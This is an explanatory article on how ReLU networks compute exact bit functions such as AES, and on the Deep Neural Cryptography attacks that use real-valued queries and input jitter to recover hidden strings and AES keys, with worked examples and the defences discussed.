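# Real-valued input attacks on neural networks that compute exact discrete functions

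## How ReLU networks compute exact functions on bits

Real-valued input attacks target neural networks built to compute an exact function on bits, such as encryption under a secret key. Such a network gives the right answer on every string of 0s and 1s. But like any neural network, it takes real numbers as inputs, so anyone who can query it can also send it 0.3 or -7. The function is undefined at these values, so the network's output depends on how the builder wired it. That output may also depend on the secret key in ways that cipher designers had no reason to consider.

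*Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer et al., 2026) established the subject as a research area at EUROCRYPT, one of the main cryptography conferences. The paper defines correctness and security for networks that implement ciphers, extracts the key from the most straightforward network for AES, the standard cipher for bulk encryption, and describes a different construction that it proves secure. The attacked networks are built from single neurons that each pick out one bit string.

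### ReLU networks

A ReLU network alternates two steps. First, a linear map computes weighted sums of its inputs, using fixed weights, and adds a constant to each. Each result then goes through ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. One weighted sum and its ReLU make up a neuron, and neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. The final step is usually a linear map without a ReLU.

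Both steps are continuous, so the output of a ReLU network never jumps. It is also piecewise linear. Each ReLU is either on, passing its number through, or off, giving 0. Near almost any input, none of them switches, so the whole network is a chain of linear maps, which combine into one linear map. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a paper on stealing network weights, expresses this map as a matrix that depends on the input. The input space therefore splits into regions with flat borders, each with its own linear map, and neighbouring maps agree where the regions meet.

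A ReLU network that computes a function on bits has slopes and kinks, which the function itself lacks because it has no inputs between 0 and 1. The hidden weights determine where these slopes and kinks lie, which matters to an attacker.

### Corner functions

The set of all n-bit strings forms the Boolean cube, with each string as one corner. For n = 3 it is an ordinary cube with eight corners, from 000 to 111. A function that maps n bits to one bit assigns a 0 or a 1 to every corner.

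The simplest such function, apart from a constant, gives 1 at a single corner and 0 at all the others. A single ReLU can compute it, and a ReLU that does so is called a corner function. Adi Shamir, who co-wrote the EUROCRYPT paper, gives ReLU(x1 - x2 + x3 - 1) as an example for the corner 101 in a talk of the same name (Shamir, in *Deep Neural Cryptography*). It equals 1 at 101 and 0 at the other seven corners.

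| Corner (x1 x2 x3) | x1 - x2 + x3 - 1 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | -1 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | -2 | 0 |
| 011 | -1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | -1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 |

This construction works for any corner in any dimension. The neuron adds the entries that should be 1, subtracts the entries that should be 0, and subtracts one less than the number of 1s in the corner. The result is 1 at the chosen corner, and each wrong bit lowers it by 1. It is therefore 0 for a string with one wrong bit and negative for strings with more, so the ReLU outputs 0 for every string except the chosen one.

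A pre-activation of exactly 0 gives the correct output on bits, but any increase turns the neuron on. At the corner 100, which differs from 101 in its last bit, raising x3 from 0 to 0.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.1, while lowering x3 to -0.1 leaves the output at 0.

The steeper neuron ReLU(2x1 - 2x2 + 2x3 - 3) also outputs 1 at the corner 101, but at 001, 100 and 111 the number inside the ReLU is now -1. The two neurons give the same outputs on bits but differ between the corners. Raising x3 from 0 to 0.1 at the corner 100 leaves the steeper neuron's output at 0, because the number inside only rises from -1 to -0.8. The output stays at 0 until x3 passes 0.5.

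The width of a corner function is how far it stays above zero from its own corner, measured along an edge of the cube. The first neuron has width 1 and the steeper one has width 1/2. Inside the cube, a corner function of width w has the value ReLU(1 - d/w), where d is the sum, over all entries, of the distance to the chosen corner. The function is correct on bits for any width above 0 and up to 1. Beyond 1, it would be wrong because it would be positive at the neighbouring corners. At width 1 the function starts to rise right at the neighbouring corners, while a narrower one stays at zero around them. Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, treats the width as a parameter c of the network and analyses the case c < 1.

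Outside the cube, neither neuron's output has an upper limit. At the point (5, 0, 0), the wide neuron outputs 4 and the narrow one outputs 7, and neither value has any meaning for the original function.

### From single corners to whole functions

A ReLU network can compute any 0/1-valued function of a few bits by adding up corner functions, one for each corner where the function equals 1. Each corner function is a neuron that outputs 1 at its own corner and 0 at every other corner, so the sum on any bit string is exactly 0 or 1.

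XOR, the function that gives 1 when two bits differ, has two such corners, 10 and 01. The recipe yields x1 - x2 for one and x2 - x1 for the other, hence

XOR(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1).

Equal bits give 0 + 0, and unequal bits give 1 + 0 or 0 + 1. Over the real numbers, the same two neurons compute the distance between x1 and x2, whose graph is V-shaped and reaches 0 only on the line x1 = x2. Shamir, in an August 2025 version of *Deep Neural Cryptography*, calls this pair back-to-back because the two slopes start from the same line, and contrasts it with separated corner functions, which have a flat strip between the slopes. With width 1/2, ReLU(2x1 - 2x2 - 1) + ReLU(2x2 - 2x1 - 1) has such a strip, since it is 0 wherever x1 and x2 differ by at most 1/2.

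With this method, a function of n bits can need a neuron for nearly every one of the 2^n corners. The S-box of AES, a fixed table that replaces each byte by another, has eight output bits, each of which equals 1 at exactly 128 of the 256 corners of the 8-dimensional cube. By Shamir's count, the S-box therefore takes only 8 x 128 = 1,024 neurons in a single hidden layer. The method would be infeasible for AES as a whole. With the key fixed, every ciphertext bit equals 1 for half of all 2^128 plaintexts, so each bit would take 2^127 neurons.

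Composing small sums avoids that problem. Each sum returns exact bits, so its output can serve as the input of the next, and no error builds up however many layers the network has. If a network only approximated the S-box, errors could build up unless it had some way of correcting them along the way.

### AES as a ReLU network

AES-128 encrypts 128-bit blocks, treated as 16 bytes, with a 128-bit key. A public procedure expands the key into eleven 128-bit round keys, the first of which is the key itself. Encryption XORs the plaintext with the first round key, then runs ten rounds. Each round passes every byte through the S-box, reorders the bytes, mixes them in groups of four, and XORs in the next round key, except that the last round skips the mixing. The S-box is the only nonlinear step. The mixing spreads each byte's influence over the others, so after a few rounds every ciphertext bit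 depends on every plaintext bit.

Shamir observes that the entire cipher can be built from two kinds of operation, lookup tables from 8 bits to 8 bits and XORs of two bits. The tables implement the S-box and the mixing step's multiplications by 2 and by 3 in the cipher's finite field. The XORs handle the remaining computation. Reordering bytes requires only different wiring and no neurons. The S-boxes alone use 16 x 10 x 1,024 = 163,840 neurons, which is small for a modern network.

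The natural implementation of AES is a ReLU network built from sums of corner functions, and it is correct on every bit-valued input. *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes natural implementations as networks that match the cipher on bits and extend it continuously to the real numbers. The secret key is stored among the weights. To XOR a key bit k into an input x, the network computes ReLU(x - k) + ReLU(k - x), where k is a constant in two neurons of the first layer.

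The code that accompanies *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026) takes a key and returns a ReLU network with 128 inputs. In batches of 10,000 blocks, the simple version encrypts about 2.4 million blocks (311 megabits) a second, and a variant with merged tables encrypts about 2.9 million.

### Why training does not work

People usually create a neural network by training it on example inputs and outputs, using gradient descent to adjust the weights until the network reproduces the examples. Shamir reports that researchers have repeatedly tried to train networks to compute AES and always failed. The network can memorise its training plaintexts and ciphertexts but cannot predict the ciphertext of a new plaintext, because a good cipher destroys the simple patterns that a network could generalise from.

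*Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis* (Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2022) estimates how hard it is to train a network to compute a cipher. Once the key is fixed, each ciphertext bit is a function of the plaintext bits, and in a secure cipher that function should look random. Knowing some entries in a random function's truth table doesn't help predict the others. The paper conjectures, with experiments in support, that a standard network trained on part of such a table does no better than guessing on the missing entries. Training would then require computation on the order of 2^n, where n is the number of relevant input bits (128 for full AES).

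A cipher is still hard for a network to learn when it is cut down to a few rounds. After two rounds of AES-128, an output bit depends on only 32 input bits, but someone who sees only the cipher's inputs and outputs does not know which 32. The network must learn to ignore the other 96, and Bellini and colleagues found that the effort also grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant bits. When they wrote, nobody had trained a network to reproduce even two rounds. A later survey, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), reports that trained networks have had partial success against weakened ciphers, but that their methods do not extend to the full number of rounds.

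Networks can, however, learn single components of a cipher. An S-box has only 256 possible inputs, so a training set can include all of them and the network doesn't have to generalise. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (2019) describes trained networks that apply one key byte and the S-box with 100% accuracy, and *Recovering AES Keys with a Deep Cold Boot Attack* (2021) uses an S-box network with three layers of 512 ReLUs. Construction works for the whole cipher because the builder knows the published algorithm and can split it into pieces with at most eight input bits.

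### What such networks are for

Researchers have proposed several uses for AES inside a neural network, even though an ordinary processor runs the cipher quickly and has no difficulty with inputs like 0.3. Gerault and colleagues mention decrypting an encrypted input, verifying that an input is authorised, and embedding a secret backdoor that alters the network's normal operation. Schneier on Security's *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* (2025) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, which listed a secure watermark hidden in the output instead of the backdoor. Shamir adds training on encrypted data in federated learning, where many parties contribute to one model.

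All of these could also run as ordinary code before or after the network. The argument for putting them inside depends on the hardware. Shamir expects that chips dedicated to neural networks, such as much faster photonic ones, may become widespread. On a chip that computes only network layers, a cipher must be built from those layers. Much of the practical motivation depends on this forecast.

Some evidence suggests that ciphers can already benefit from AI hardware. In *Repurposing Neural Networks for Efficient Cryptographic Computation*, Jin, Ma and Lin (2025) present TensorCrypt, which translates existing cipher code, statement by statement, into a network for Google's TensorFlow software. They too build their networks instead of training them, and they call learning cryptographic computation "extremely challenging" in the slides for their talk, *TensorCrypt* (2025). On inputs above a million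 blocks, their AES network encrypted up to 4.09 times as fast as the best graphics-card implementation they could find and test, but below 10,000 blocks the two performed about the same. For the ciphers ChaCha20 and Salsa20, the speedup was a little over fivefold. The AES network also ran on Google's TPU chips, about ten times as fast as on a conventional processor.

TensorCrypt, however, is not a ReLU network. Its layers include table lookups and bitwise XORs, which work on whole numbers and are undefined for an input such as 0.3. Its security proof shows that the translated cipher passes through the same internal states as the original program, so a person watching those states learns nothing extra, but it does not address real-valued inputs. Those inputs become an issue when the available hardware lacks these whole-number operations. Jin and colleagues met a mild form of this problem on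 a Google Pixel phone, where TensorFlow supported so few operators on the graphics processor that they ran their ciphers on the main processor instead.

### The attacker, and two separate requirements

The attacker can submit any vector of real numbers, see the exact output, and use it to choose the next input. Such an input is called a real-valued query when the network is specified only on bits. The weights and all intermediate values stay hidden. The network's design is public, as is usual in cryptography, and only the key is secret. In Shamir's illustration, the attacker submits a "plaintext" with bits such as 0.3, -7 and π, and receives a "ciphertext" that begins with -2.7 and √2. The attacker can also jitter an input, raising or lowering one entry by a tiny amount to see whether the output changes, whereas the smallest possible change to a digital cipher's input is flipping one bit.

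How generous these assumptions are to the attacker depends on how the network is used. A user who gets ciphertext back from an encrypting network sees its exact output, but if the network decrypts a prompt and passes the result to a language model, an outsider sees only how the language model responds. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* describes a shift in research on extracting network weights, from attackers who see exact outputs to attackers who see only the final classification.

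Gerault and colleagues require a network that implements a cipher to be both correct and secure. It is correct if, on every bit-valued input, it outputs exactly the bits that the cipher would. It is secure if real-valued queries reveal nothing about the key beyond what an attacker could already learn from bit-valued queries. To prove that a given network is secure, it is enough to show that someone limited to bit-valued queries could work out the answer to every real-valued query without knowing the key.

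Neither correctness nor security implies the other. A network that outputs 0 for every input is perfectly secure but useless, while the natural implementation of AES is correct but lets an attacker read out the key. Security is defined relative to the cipher, so a network that implements a weak cipher is weak even if real-valued queries give the attacker no extra power. Functions without a secret key, such as checking a digital signature, need a different definition, because the danger is that the network accepts a forgery made of real numbers.

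Correctness would be enough if inputs could only be bits. Shamir attributes that restriction to 2022 work by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, and considers it unreasonable for a machine that computes with real numbers throughout.

A network can partly enforce the restriction to bits by clipping each input entry x to ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1), which takes two neurons per entry. This maps values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, but leaves values in between, such as 0.3, unchanged. Bits also stay the same, so the network remains correct on them. Clipping removes one of the two directions in which a small perturbation can move a bit, since an entry at 0 can only increase and an entry at 1 can only decrease. However, no ReLU network can map every real number to 0 or 1 while leaving both bits unchanged, because it computes a continuous function, and a continuous function that equals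 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 must take every value in between.

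## Finding a hidden bit string with real-valued queries

Even a network with a single neuron can leak a secret. Suppose a device computes a corner function whose corner is an n-bit password, stored in the function's weights. The attacker knows that the device computes a corner function but doesn't know the corner. Shamir uses this search problem to compare bit-valued and real-valued queries before considering ciphers.

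### Bit-valued queries

An attacker limited to binary inputs can only try passwords one at a time. Every wrong guess returns 0, whether it has one wrong bit or a hundred, so each failure rules out only the string that was tried.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves this using an opponent who postpones choosing the password and answers 0 to every query while at least two strings remain possible. Each answer eliminates at most one string, and every remaining string is consistent with all the answers so far. The attacker can't be certain until only one string is left, which takes 2^n - 1 queries in the worst case. Even if the password is chosen at random, the attacker's chance of success after q queries and a final guess is at most (q + 1)/2^n.

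For a 128-bit password, 2^n is about 3.4 x 10^38. Shamir notes that Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, solves this problem with only about 2^(n/2) queries if the box accepts superpositions of bit strings. For 128 bits, that is still about 1.8 x 10^19 queries.

### One query per bit

With real-valued queries, Shamir finds the corner in n queries. The attacker starts at the centre of the cube, (0.5, ..., 0.5), and adds n to one entry at a time, leaving the others at 0.5. The i-th secret bit is 1 if the output for the i-th query is positive, and 0 if the output is 0.

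A little algebra explains why. Let s_i be +1 if the i-th secret bit is 1 and -1 if it is 0. For a corner function of width 1, the number inside the ReLU equals

1 - n/2 + s_1(x_1 - 1/2) + ... + s_n(x_n - 1/2).

At the centre every bracket is 0, which leaves 1 - n/2. Adding n to the i-th entry changes this to 1 + n/2 if the i-th secret bit is 1 and to 1 - 3n/2 if it is 0. The first value is always positive and the second always negative, so the ReLU's output is nonzero only when the bit is 1.

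For n = 3 and the corner 101, the input to the ReLU is x1 - x2 + x3 - 1, and the three queries give the following values.

| Query | Inside the ReLU | Output | Secret bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) | -3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The plane where the number inside the ReLU equals 0 separates the secret corner from the rest of the cube. The signs s_1, ..., s_n, which encode the secret string, determine the plane's tilt. The tilt has almost no visible effect at the corners of the cube, because all but one lie on the plane or on its negative side, where the ReLU outputs 0. Far outside the cube, which side of the plane a point is on depends mainly on the tilt, and each of Shamir's queries tests one sign.

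The attacker can prepare all n queries in advance because none depends on an earlier answer. The attacker needs to know only whether each output is positive. With only this information, n is the minimum number of queries, because fewer than n yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish 2^n strings.

Making the corner function narrower doesn't stop the attack. For width w, the two values inside the ReLU become 1 + n/(2w) and 1 - 3n/(2w), which move further apart as w shrinks. For example, the narrower neuron for 101, ReLU(2x1 - 2x2 + 2x3 - 3), outputs 4 where the wider one outputs 2.5. It still outputs 0 for the middle bit.

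Shamir calls the difference between the two query counts a provably exponential gap. The bound for bit-valued queries still holds for any attacker who sends only bits. Its proof assumes that an answer can eliminate only one string, whereas each of Shamir's real-valued queries eliminates half of those that remain.

### Fewer queries with higher precision

Shamir's attack uses only the sign of the ReLU's input. If the attacker can read the output exactly, two queries recover a string of any length. This variant is derived from the formula above, not taken from the literature.

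Instead of moving one entry by n, the attacker moves all of them at once, by n, 2n, 4n and so on, doubling each time. The number inside the ReLU becomes

1 - n/2 + nM, where M = s_1 + 2s_2 + 4s_3 + ... + 2^(n-1)s_n.

Every choice of signs gives a different odd value of M, so M determines the whole string. If M is positive, the output is positive and the attacker can solve for M. If M is negative, the output is 0, and the attacker repeats the query with all the steps reversed, which replaces M by -M. Since M is odd, it is never 0, so exactly one of the two outputs is positive.

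For the corner 101, the steps are 3, 6 and 12, and the query is (3.5, 6.5, 12.5). The output is 3.5 - 6.5 + 12.5 - 1 = 8.5. Solving 1 - 1.5 + 3M = 8.5 gives M = 3. The only way to get 3 by adding or subtracting 1, 2 and 4 is 1 - 2 + 4, and the signs +, -, + correspond to the bits 101. The reversed query, (-2.5, -5.5, -11.5), makes the ReLU's input -9.5, so the output is 0.

One query cannot replace these two when n is at least 2. Each string has a complement, in which every bit is flipped. The two strings have opposite signs s_i, so at any input the numbers inside their ReLUs add up to 2 - n, which is not positive. At least one of the two corner functions therefore outputs 0. So every query returns 0 for at least half of all possible passwords, and an attacker who receives a 0 cannot yet tell those passwords apart.

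Two outputs can carry all n bits of the secret only if they have enough digits. For n = 128, the largest input entry would be about 2^134, and the attacker would have to distinguish 2^127 possible positive outputs. But the common 64-bit floating-point format keeps only 53 significant binary digits. Kim and Lee point out that any neural network must run in finite precision.

Intermediate versions of the attack work on real hardware. The attacker can leave most entries at 0.5 and apply the doubling steps to one block of bits at a time. With three blocks of at most 43 bits, every number in the calculation stays exact in the 64-bit format, and six queries recover a 128-bit password. The one-query-per-bit attack uses only the values 0.5 and 128.5 and has to distinguish an output of 65 from 0. In a later version of the talk, Shamir likewise says that the exponential gap does not depend on high-precision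 real numbers.

### Clipping makes this search hard again

All of these queries lie outside the cube. When n is at least 3, a query that moves only one entry away from the centre must leave the cube to produce a positive output, because the step must exceed n/2 - 1. An obvious defence is to clip the inputs to the cube.

Clipping inputs to [0, 1] stops the hidden-corner search. It changes Shamir's query (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5, 0.5), where every corner function on three bits, including the one for 101, outputs 0, so the query reveals nothing about the hidden string. Clipping also stops the doubling attack, because its two inputs become 111 and 000 and the attacker tests only those two passwords.

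The following argument, again a derivation and not a published theorem, shows that choosing inputs more cleverly would not help much. Inside the cube, a corner function of width 1 is positive only at points whose distance from its corner, summed over all entries, is less than 1. If one query point is this close to two different corners, those corners are less than 2 apart, so they differ in exactly one bit. A third corner this close to the point would have to differ from each of the other two in exactly one bit. This is impossible because flipping one bit changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and three strings cannot all differ in that respect. A clipped query can therefore give a positive output for at most two of the 2^n possible passwords.

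Angluin's argument now applies with a small change. If an opponent answers 0 to every query, each query rules out at most two candidates instead of one, so the attacker needs at least 2^(n-1) queries in the worst case.

That number of queries is also sufficient. The attacker pairs the corners along parallel edges of the cube and queries one point on each edge, a quarter of the way along. The output is 0.75 if the password is the nearer corner and 0.25 if it is the farther one. Clipping reduces the advantage of real-valued queries from exponential to a factor of two. For corner functions of width 1/2 or less, even that advantage disappears, because no point is close enough to two corners to test both.

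A billion clipped queries would have less than a 10^-28 chance of finding a random 128-bit password. However, Shamir and his co-authors recover all 128 bits of an AES key from a clipped network.

### The same function as a polynomial

Complexity theorists studied a similar question years earlier, using polynomials instead of ReLU networks. They also extended a function on bits to other numbers and asked what someone could learn by evaluating the extension on inputs that are not bit strings.

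The simplest such extension is the multilinear extension, the only polynomial that agrees with the function on all bit strings and has no variable raised to a power above 1. Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization* (2008), build it from one polynomial per corner. The polynomial for the corner 101 is x1(1 - x2)x3, which, like the corner function, equals 1 at 101 and 0 at the other corners. The multilinear extension is the sum of these polynomials over the corners where the function equals 1, just as a natural implementation is the sum of the corner functions. For XOR, the extension is x1(1 - x2) + (1 - x1)x2.

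Juma, Kabanets and colleagues (2007), in *The Black-Box Query Complexity of Polynomial Summation*, observed that the value of this extension at the centre of the cube equals the average of the function over all 2^n bit strings. Each factor, x_i or 1 - x_i, is 1/2 there, so each corner's product is 1/2^n. The sum is therefore the number of corners where the function equals 1, divided by 2^n, and a single query replaces 2^n evaluations. For XOR, the value at the centre is 1/2, since two of its four inputs give 1.

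Querying a natural implementation at the centre reveals nothing. Every corner is at distance n/2 from the centre, so for n ≥ 2 every corner function, and therefore any sum of them, outputs 0 there. For example, the ReLU version of XOR gives 0 at (0.5, 0.5) while the polynomial gives 1/2, although the two agree on all bit inputs.

The hidden-corner search differs even more between the two. Clipping protects a single corner function because its output is 0 over most of the cube, but the polynomial for a corner is positive everywhere in the interior. For n = 3, an attacker could query (2/3, 3/4, 5/6), whose numerators are the primes 2, 3 and 5. If the secret is 101, the output is 2/3 x 1/4 x 5/6 = 10/72. Multiplying by 72 gives 10 = 2 x 5, so the first and third bits are 1. It follows directly from the product formula that, with more primes, the same method finds a string of any length in one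 query if the output is exact. Clipping doesn't change the query because its entries are already between 0 and 1. A ReLU network could not compute this polynomial exactly, because products of variables are not piecewise linear.

Juma and colleagues studied the average because it would count the solutions of a logical formula, a problem believed to be very hard. A standard technique turns a formula into a polynomial by replacing each AND with a multiplication. But a variable that occurs in several parts of the formula is then multiplied by itself, so the polynomial is usually not multilinear. Juma and colleagues proved that if the polynomial may contain squares of variables, finding its sum over the cube only by evaluating it takes 2^n queries, as many as with bits alone, so real-valued queries lose their advantage.

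Aaronson and Wigderson proved the same bound for deciding whether the function equals 1 anywhere, which is closer to the password search. Suppose an attacker has made fewer than 2^n queries and received 0 each time. By linear algebra, there is a multilinear polynomial that is 0 at every queried point but 1 at some corner. Multiplying it by the product for that corner gives a polynomial in which no variable has a power above 2. This polynomial is still 0 at every queried point, and that corner is the only one where it equals 1, with every other corner giving 0. The attacker's answers are therefore consistent both with a hidden corner and with none.

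This case differs from Shamir's in how much the attacker knows about the extension. In the password search, the attacker knows the formula of the corner function except for the signs, and can work those out from an output far from the cube. In Aaronson and Wigderson's proof, the values outside the cube can be any that a polynomial of the permitted degree allows. Choosing these values at random is enough to hide the corner, at least over finite number systems. If the polynomial is chosen at random from those that mark a random corner, the chance that t queries include that corner is at most t/2^n.

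## Recovering an AES key by changing one input slightly

The natural implementation of AES first XORs each plaintext bit with a key bit. Because no single neuron stores the whole key, the search for a hidden corner does not carry over. Shamir instead attacks the XOR by slightly changing one plaintext entry at a time and observing the ciphertext. A few hundred queries recover the first round key, which for AES-128 is the key itself. Almost every block cipher starts with such an XOR, so the attack is not specific to AES.

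### The test for one key bit

With back-to-back corner functions, the XOR of a plaintext entry x and a key bit k is |x - k|. The attacker takes an ordinary plaintext in which x = 0 and sends two altered copies, one with x = e and one with x = -e, where e is a number such as 0.1. If k = 0, the XOR outputs e both times. If k = 1, it outputs 1 - e for x = e and 1 + e for x = -e. The key bit is therefore 0 if the two ciphertexts are equal and 1 if they differ.

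In effect, the attacker checks whether the V-shaped graph of |x - k| has its tip at x = 0. A commenter on Schneier on Security described the attack as finding where this bend lies along the coordinate the attacker controls.

Bit-valued queries cannot recover the key this way. In differential cryptanalysis, a standard method against block ciphers, the attacker encrypts pairs of plaintexts that differ in chosen bits and studies how the difference spreads. XORing a key into the data does not change this difference, because flipping x flips the result whatever k is. Over the real numbers, the two results of the XOR are 0 apart when k = 0 and 2e apart when k = 1, so the difference reveals the key bit. Shamir calls jitter a stronger form of differential cryptanalysis.

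The step e does not have to be small, since |e| and |-e| are equal for every e, but it can be too small. With a step of 10^-9 in 32-bit floating point, 1 - e and 1 + e both round to 1, so every key bit would look like a 0.

The attack uses two queries per bit, so a 128-bit round key takes 256 queries. The attacker can prepare them all in advance and only needs to know whether two outputs are equal, so a checksum of each ciphertext would be enough. In one version of the talk, Shamir supplies the key as extra inputs hidden from the attacker instead of storing it in the weights. The attack is the same because |x - k| is the same function in both cases.

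The attack also works on a network that decrypts. Decryption starts by XORing the ciphertext with the last round key, so the same test recovers that key. In AES-128, anyone who knows one complete round key can run the key expansion backwards to get the original key.

### One bit in numbers

Suppose the first plaintext byte is 00000000 and the attacker wants the first key bit. For brevity, let the other seven bits of that key byte be 0. The table shows the values for the two queries, with e = 0.1, after the XOR and after the S-box, both built from corner functions of width 1. These values follow from the public S-box table, which maps 00000000 to 01100011 and 10000000 to 11001101.

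| Key bit | Entry sent | After the XOR | The eight S-box outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 1.0 |
| 0 | -0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9, 1.0, 0.1, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 1.0 |
| 1 | -0.1 | 1.1 | 1.4, 1.5, 0.3, 0.3, 1.4, 1.4, 0.3, 1.3 |

When the key bit is 0, the S-box receives the same eight numbers in both queries and so returns the same eight outputs. The two ciphertexts are therefore identical, although neither the S-box values nor the ciphertexts consist of bits.

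When the key bit is 1, all eight outputs differ between the two queries. At 0.9, the S-box's input lies on the cube's edge between 10000000 and 00000000, and the output is a weighted average of the two table entries. At 1.1, the input lies outside the cube. There, the corner function for 10000000 rises above 1, and the corner functions for its seven other neighbours, whose inputs were exactly 0 at the corner, all turn on. The S-box's inputs differ by 0.2 between the two queries, but its outputs differ by up to 0.5.

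### Separated corner functions

A builder might hope to stop the attack with narrower corner functions. With width 1/2, the XOR becomes

ReLU(2x - 2k - 1) + ReLU(2k - 2x - 1).

This makes the attacker's task easier near x = 0. If k = 0, both ReLUs are off and the output stays at 0 for every x between -1/2 and 1/2. If k = 1, the output is 1 - 2x, so moving x from 0 to 0.1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.8, and moving x from 0 to -0.1 raises it to 1.2.

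The attacker therefore only has to check whether the ciphertext changes. According to Shamir, when x = 0 the output is always stable if the key bit is 0 and usually jitters if it is 1. The attacker can use one unchanged plaintext as the reference for all the bits, so 129 queries are enough, compared with 256 for the back-to-back version. The same test fails on back-to-back corner functions because a small step changes the output for both values of k, from 0 to 0.1 or from 1 to 0.9. Comparing +e with -e works for both constructions.

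Narrow corner functions also weaken the argument for clipping. Clipping turns -e into 0, which removes one of the two queries that the back-to-back attack compares, so the clipped back-to-back version needs a different attack, through the S-box. The attack on the separated version needs only the step to +e, which clipping does not affect.

### Why ten rounds do not hide the answer

The jitter attack compares two ciphertexts, so it doesn't need to trace a ciphertext back to the key, which AES's ten rounds are designed to prevent. The network is deterministic, and the jittered entry affects the rest of the computation only through the output of its XOR. If that output is the same in both queries, every later layer receives the same numbers, and the ciphertexts are equal no matter how many rounds follow.

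Rounding errors do not affect this equality around x = 0. When k = 0, the two ReLUs output e and 0 in one query and 0 and e in the other, so their sum is exactly e both times. Around x = 1, a step of 0.1 can break the equality. In 64-bit arithmetic, 1.1 - 1 comes out as 0.10000000000000009 and 1 - 0.9 as 0.09999999999999998, and the later rounds could enlarge the difference. A step of 1/8 avoids this problem because binary numbers can represent it exactly.

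By contrast, the attacker can detect a difference only if it reaches the ciphertext. It can disappear on a single connection. For example, a later XOR with 1 outputs 0.1 for both 1.1 and 0.9. But the mixing step spreads a change in one byte to four bytes in the first round and to all sixteen in the second. For the ciphertexts to match by accident, the difference would have to disappear on every connection at once. The same spreading that makes AES hard to analyse with bits therefore helps this attacker detect a difference.

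### Accidental matches

An accidental match is most likely at the first S-box, before the change has spread. With corner functions of width 1, the S-box always gives different outputs for the two queries. If its output byte contains a 1, the output for that bit is larger by at least e when the entry moves out of the cube than when it moves in. Only the input 01010010 gives an output byte with no 1s, and checking its eight neighbours in the table shows that the two queries give different outputs there too.

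With narrow corner functions, the S-box input 01010010 is an exception. All eight output bits are 0 and stay at 0 when an input bit changes slightly, so the change doesn't reach the ciphertext. If the attacker uses the all-zero plaintext and a key byte is 01010010, a slight change at any of that byte's eight bit positions leaves the ciphertext unchanged, and the attacker misreads the byte as 00000000. A random AES-128 key has about a 6% chance of containing at least one byte with this value.

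The attack can misread a key bit of 1 as 0 if the difference disappears, but it cannot misread a 0 as 1, because equal inputs to a layer always give equal outputs.

A further test around x = 1, where |x - k| has its minimum if k = 1, exposes the mistake. The ciphertexts agree around x = 0 if the key bit is 0 and around x = 1 if it is 1, so at least one of the two comparisons must show agreement. If only one does, it gives the right bit. If both do, a difference has vanished by accident, and the attacker repeats the test after changing another bit of the same plaintext byte, which moves the S-box away from 01010010. In exact arithmetic, this procedure may leave a bit undecided at first but never returns a wrong one.

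Finally, the attacker can check the full AES-128 key by encrypting one ordinary plaintext with normal AES software and comparing the result with the network's output.

### Experimental evidence

Shamir and his co-authors report a 100% success rate against AES-128 with all its rounds. They chose the keys at random, according to an earlier abstract that Schneier on Security reproduced in February 2025.

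Shamir and his co-authors published code that demonstrates the attack on both kinds of corner function. In the sample run, the program draws a new random key for each kind and recovers all 128 bits, each time using one base plaintext and 512 pairs of inputs. The basic test needs only one pair per key bit, so using four allows cross-checks. The program counts detected and undetected errors separately, and both counts were 0 in this run. The attack takes very little time, because the 512 pairs contain only 1,024 inputs and the network can encrypt millions of blocks a second.

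The code carries a "Results Reproduced" badge from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which organises EUROCRYPT. It is not entirely clear how much the badge adds, because IACR's descriptions differ. For Fast Software Encryption, another IACR venue, *FSE 2026 Artifacts* (2026) defines the badge of the same name as meaning that an independent team reproduced the paper's main results with the authors' code. IACR's *EUROCRYPT 2026 Artifacts* (2026) describes a narrower process, in which reviewers try to run the code and check that it produces suitable outputs but do not set out to verify the paper's scientific claims. Under either description, reviewers used the authors' program rather than writing their own.

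That matters less for this attack than it would for most experiments. A reader can check by hand, with one line of algebra, whether the XOR treats +e and -e alike. The experiment was needed only to show that a difference almost always reaches the ciphertext, and the 100% success rate is strong evidence that it does.

### Other ways to build XOR

The attack does not depend on ReLUs. Shamir also considers the sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)), an older choice for neural networks that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and has no kinks. The corresponding XOR is

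c1(sigmoid(x - k + 1) + sigmoid(k - x + 1)) - c2,

where the builder chooses the constants so that the formula is correct on bits. Solving for them gives c1 ≈ -12.30 and c2 ≈ -17.98. Swapping x and k only swaps the two sigmoids, so the formula, like |x - k|, depends on the distance between x and k and not on its sign. With e = 0.1, it behaves as follows.

| Key bit | Output at x = 0.1 | Output at x = -0.1 |
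|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.827 | 1.183 |

The comparison of two ciphertexts therefore works as before. Shamir gives this formula for the XOR alone, and the published experiments use ReLU networks.

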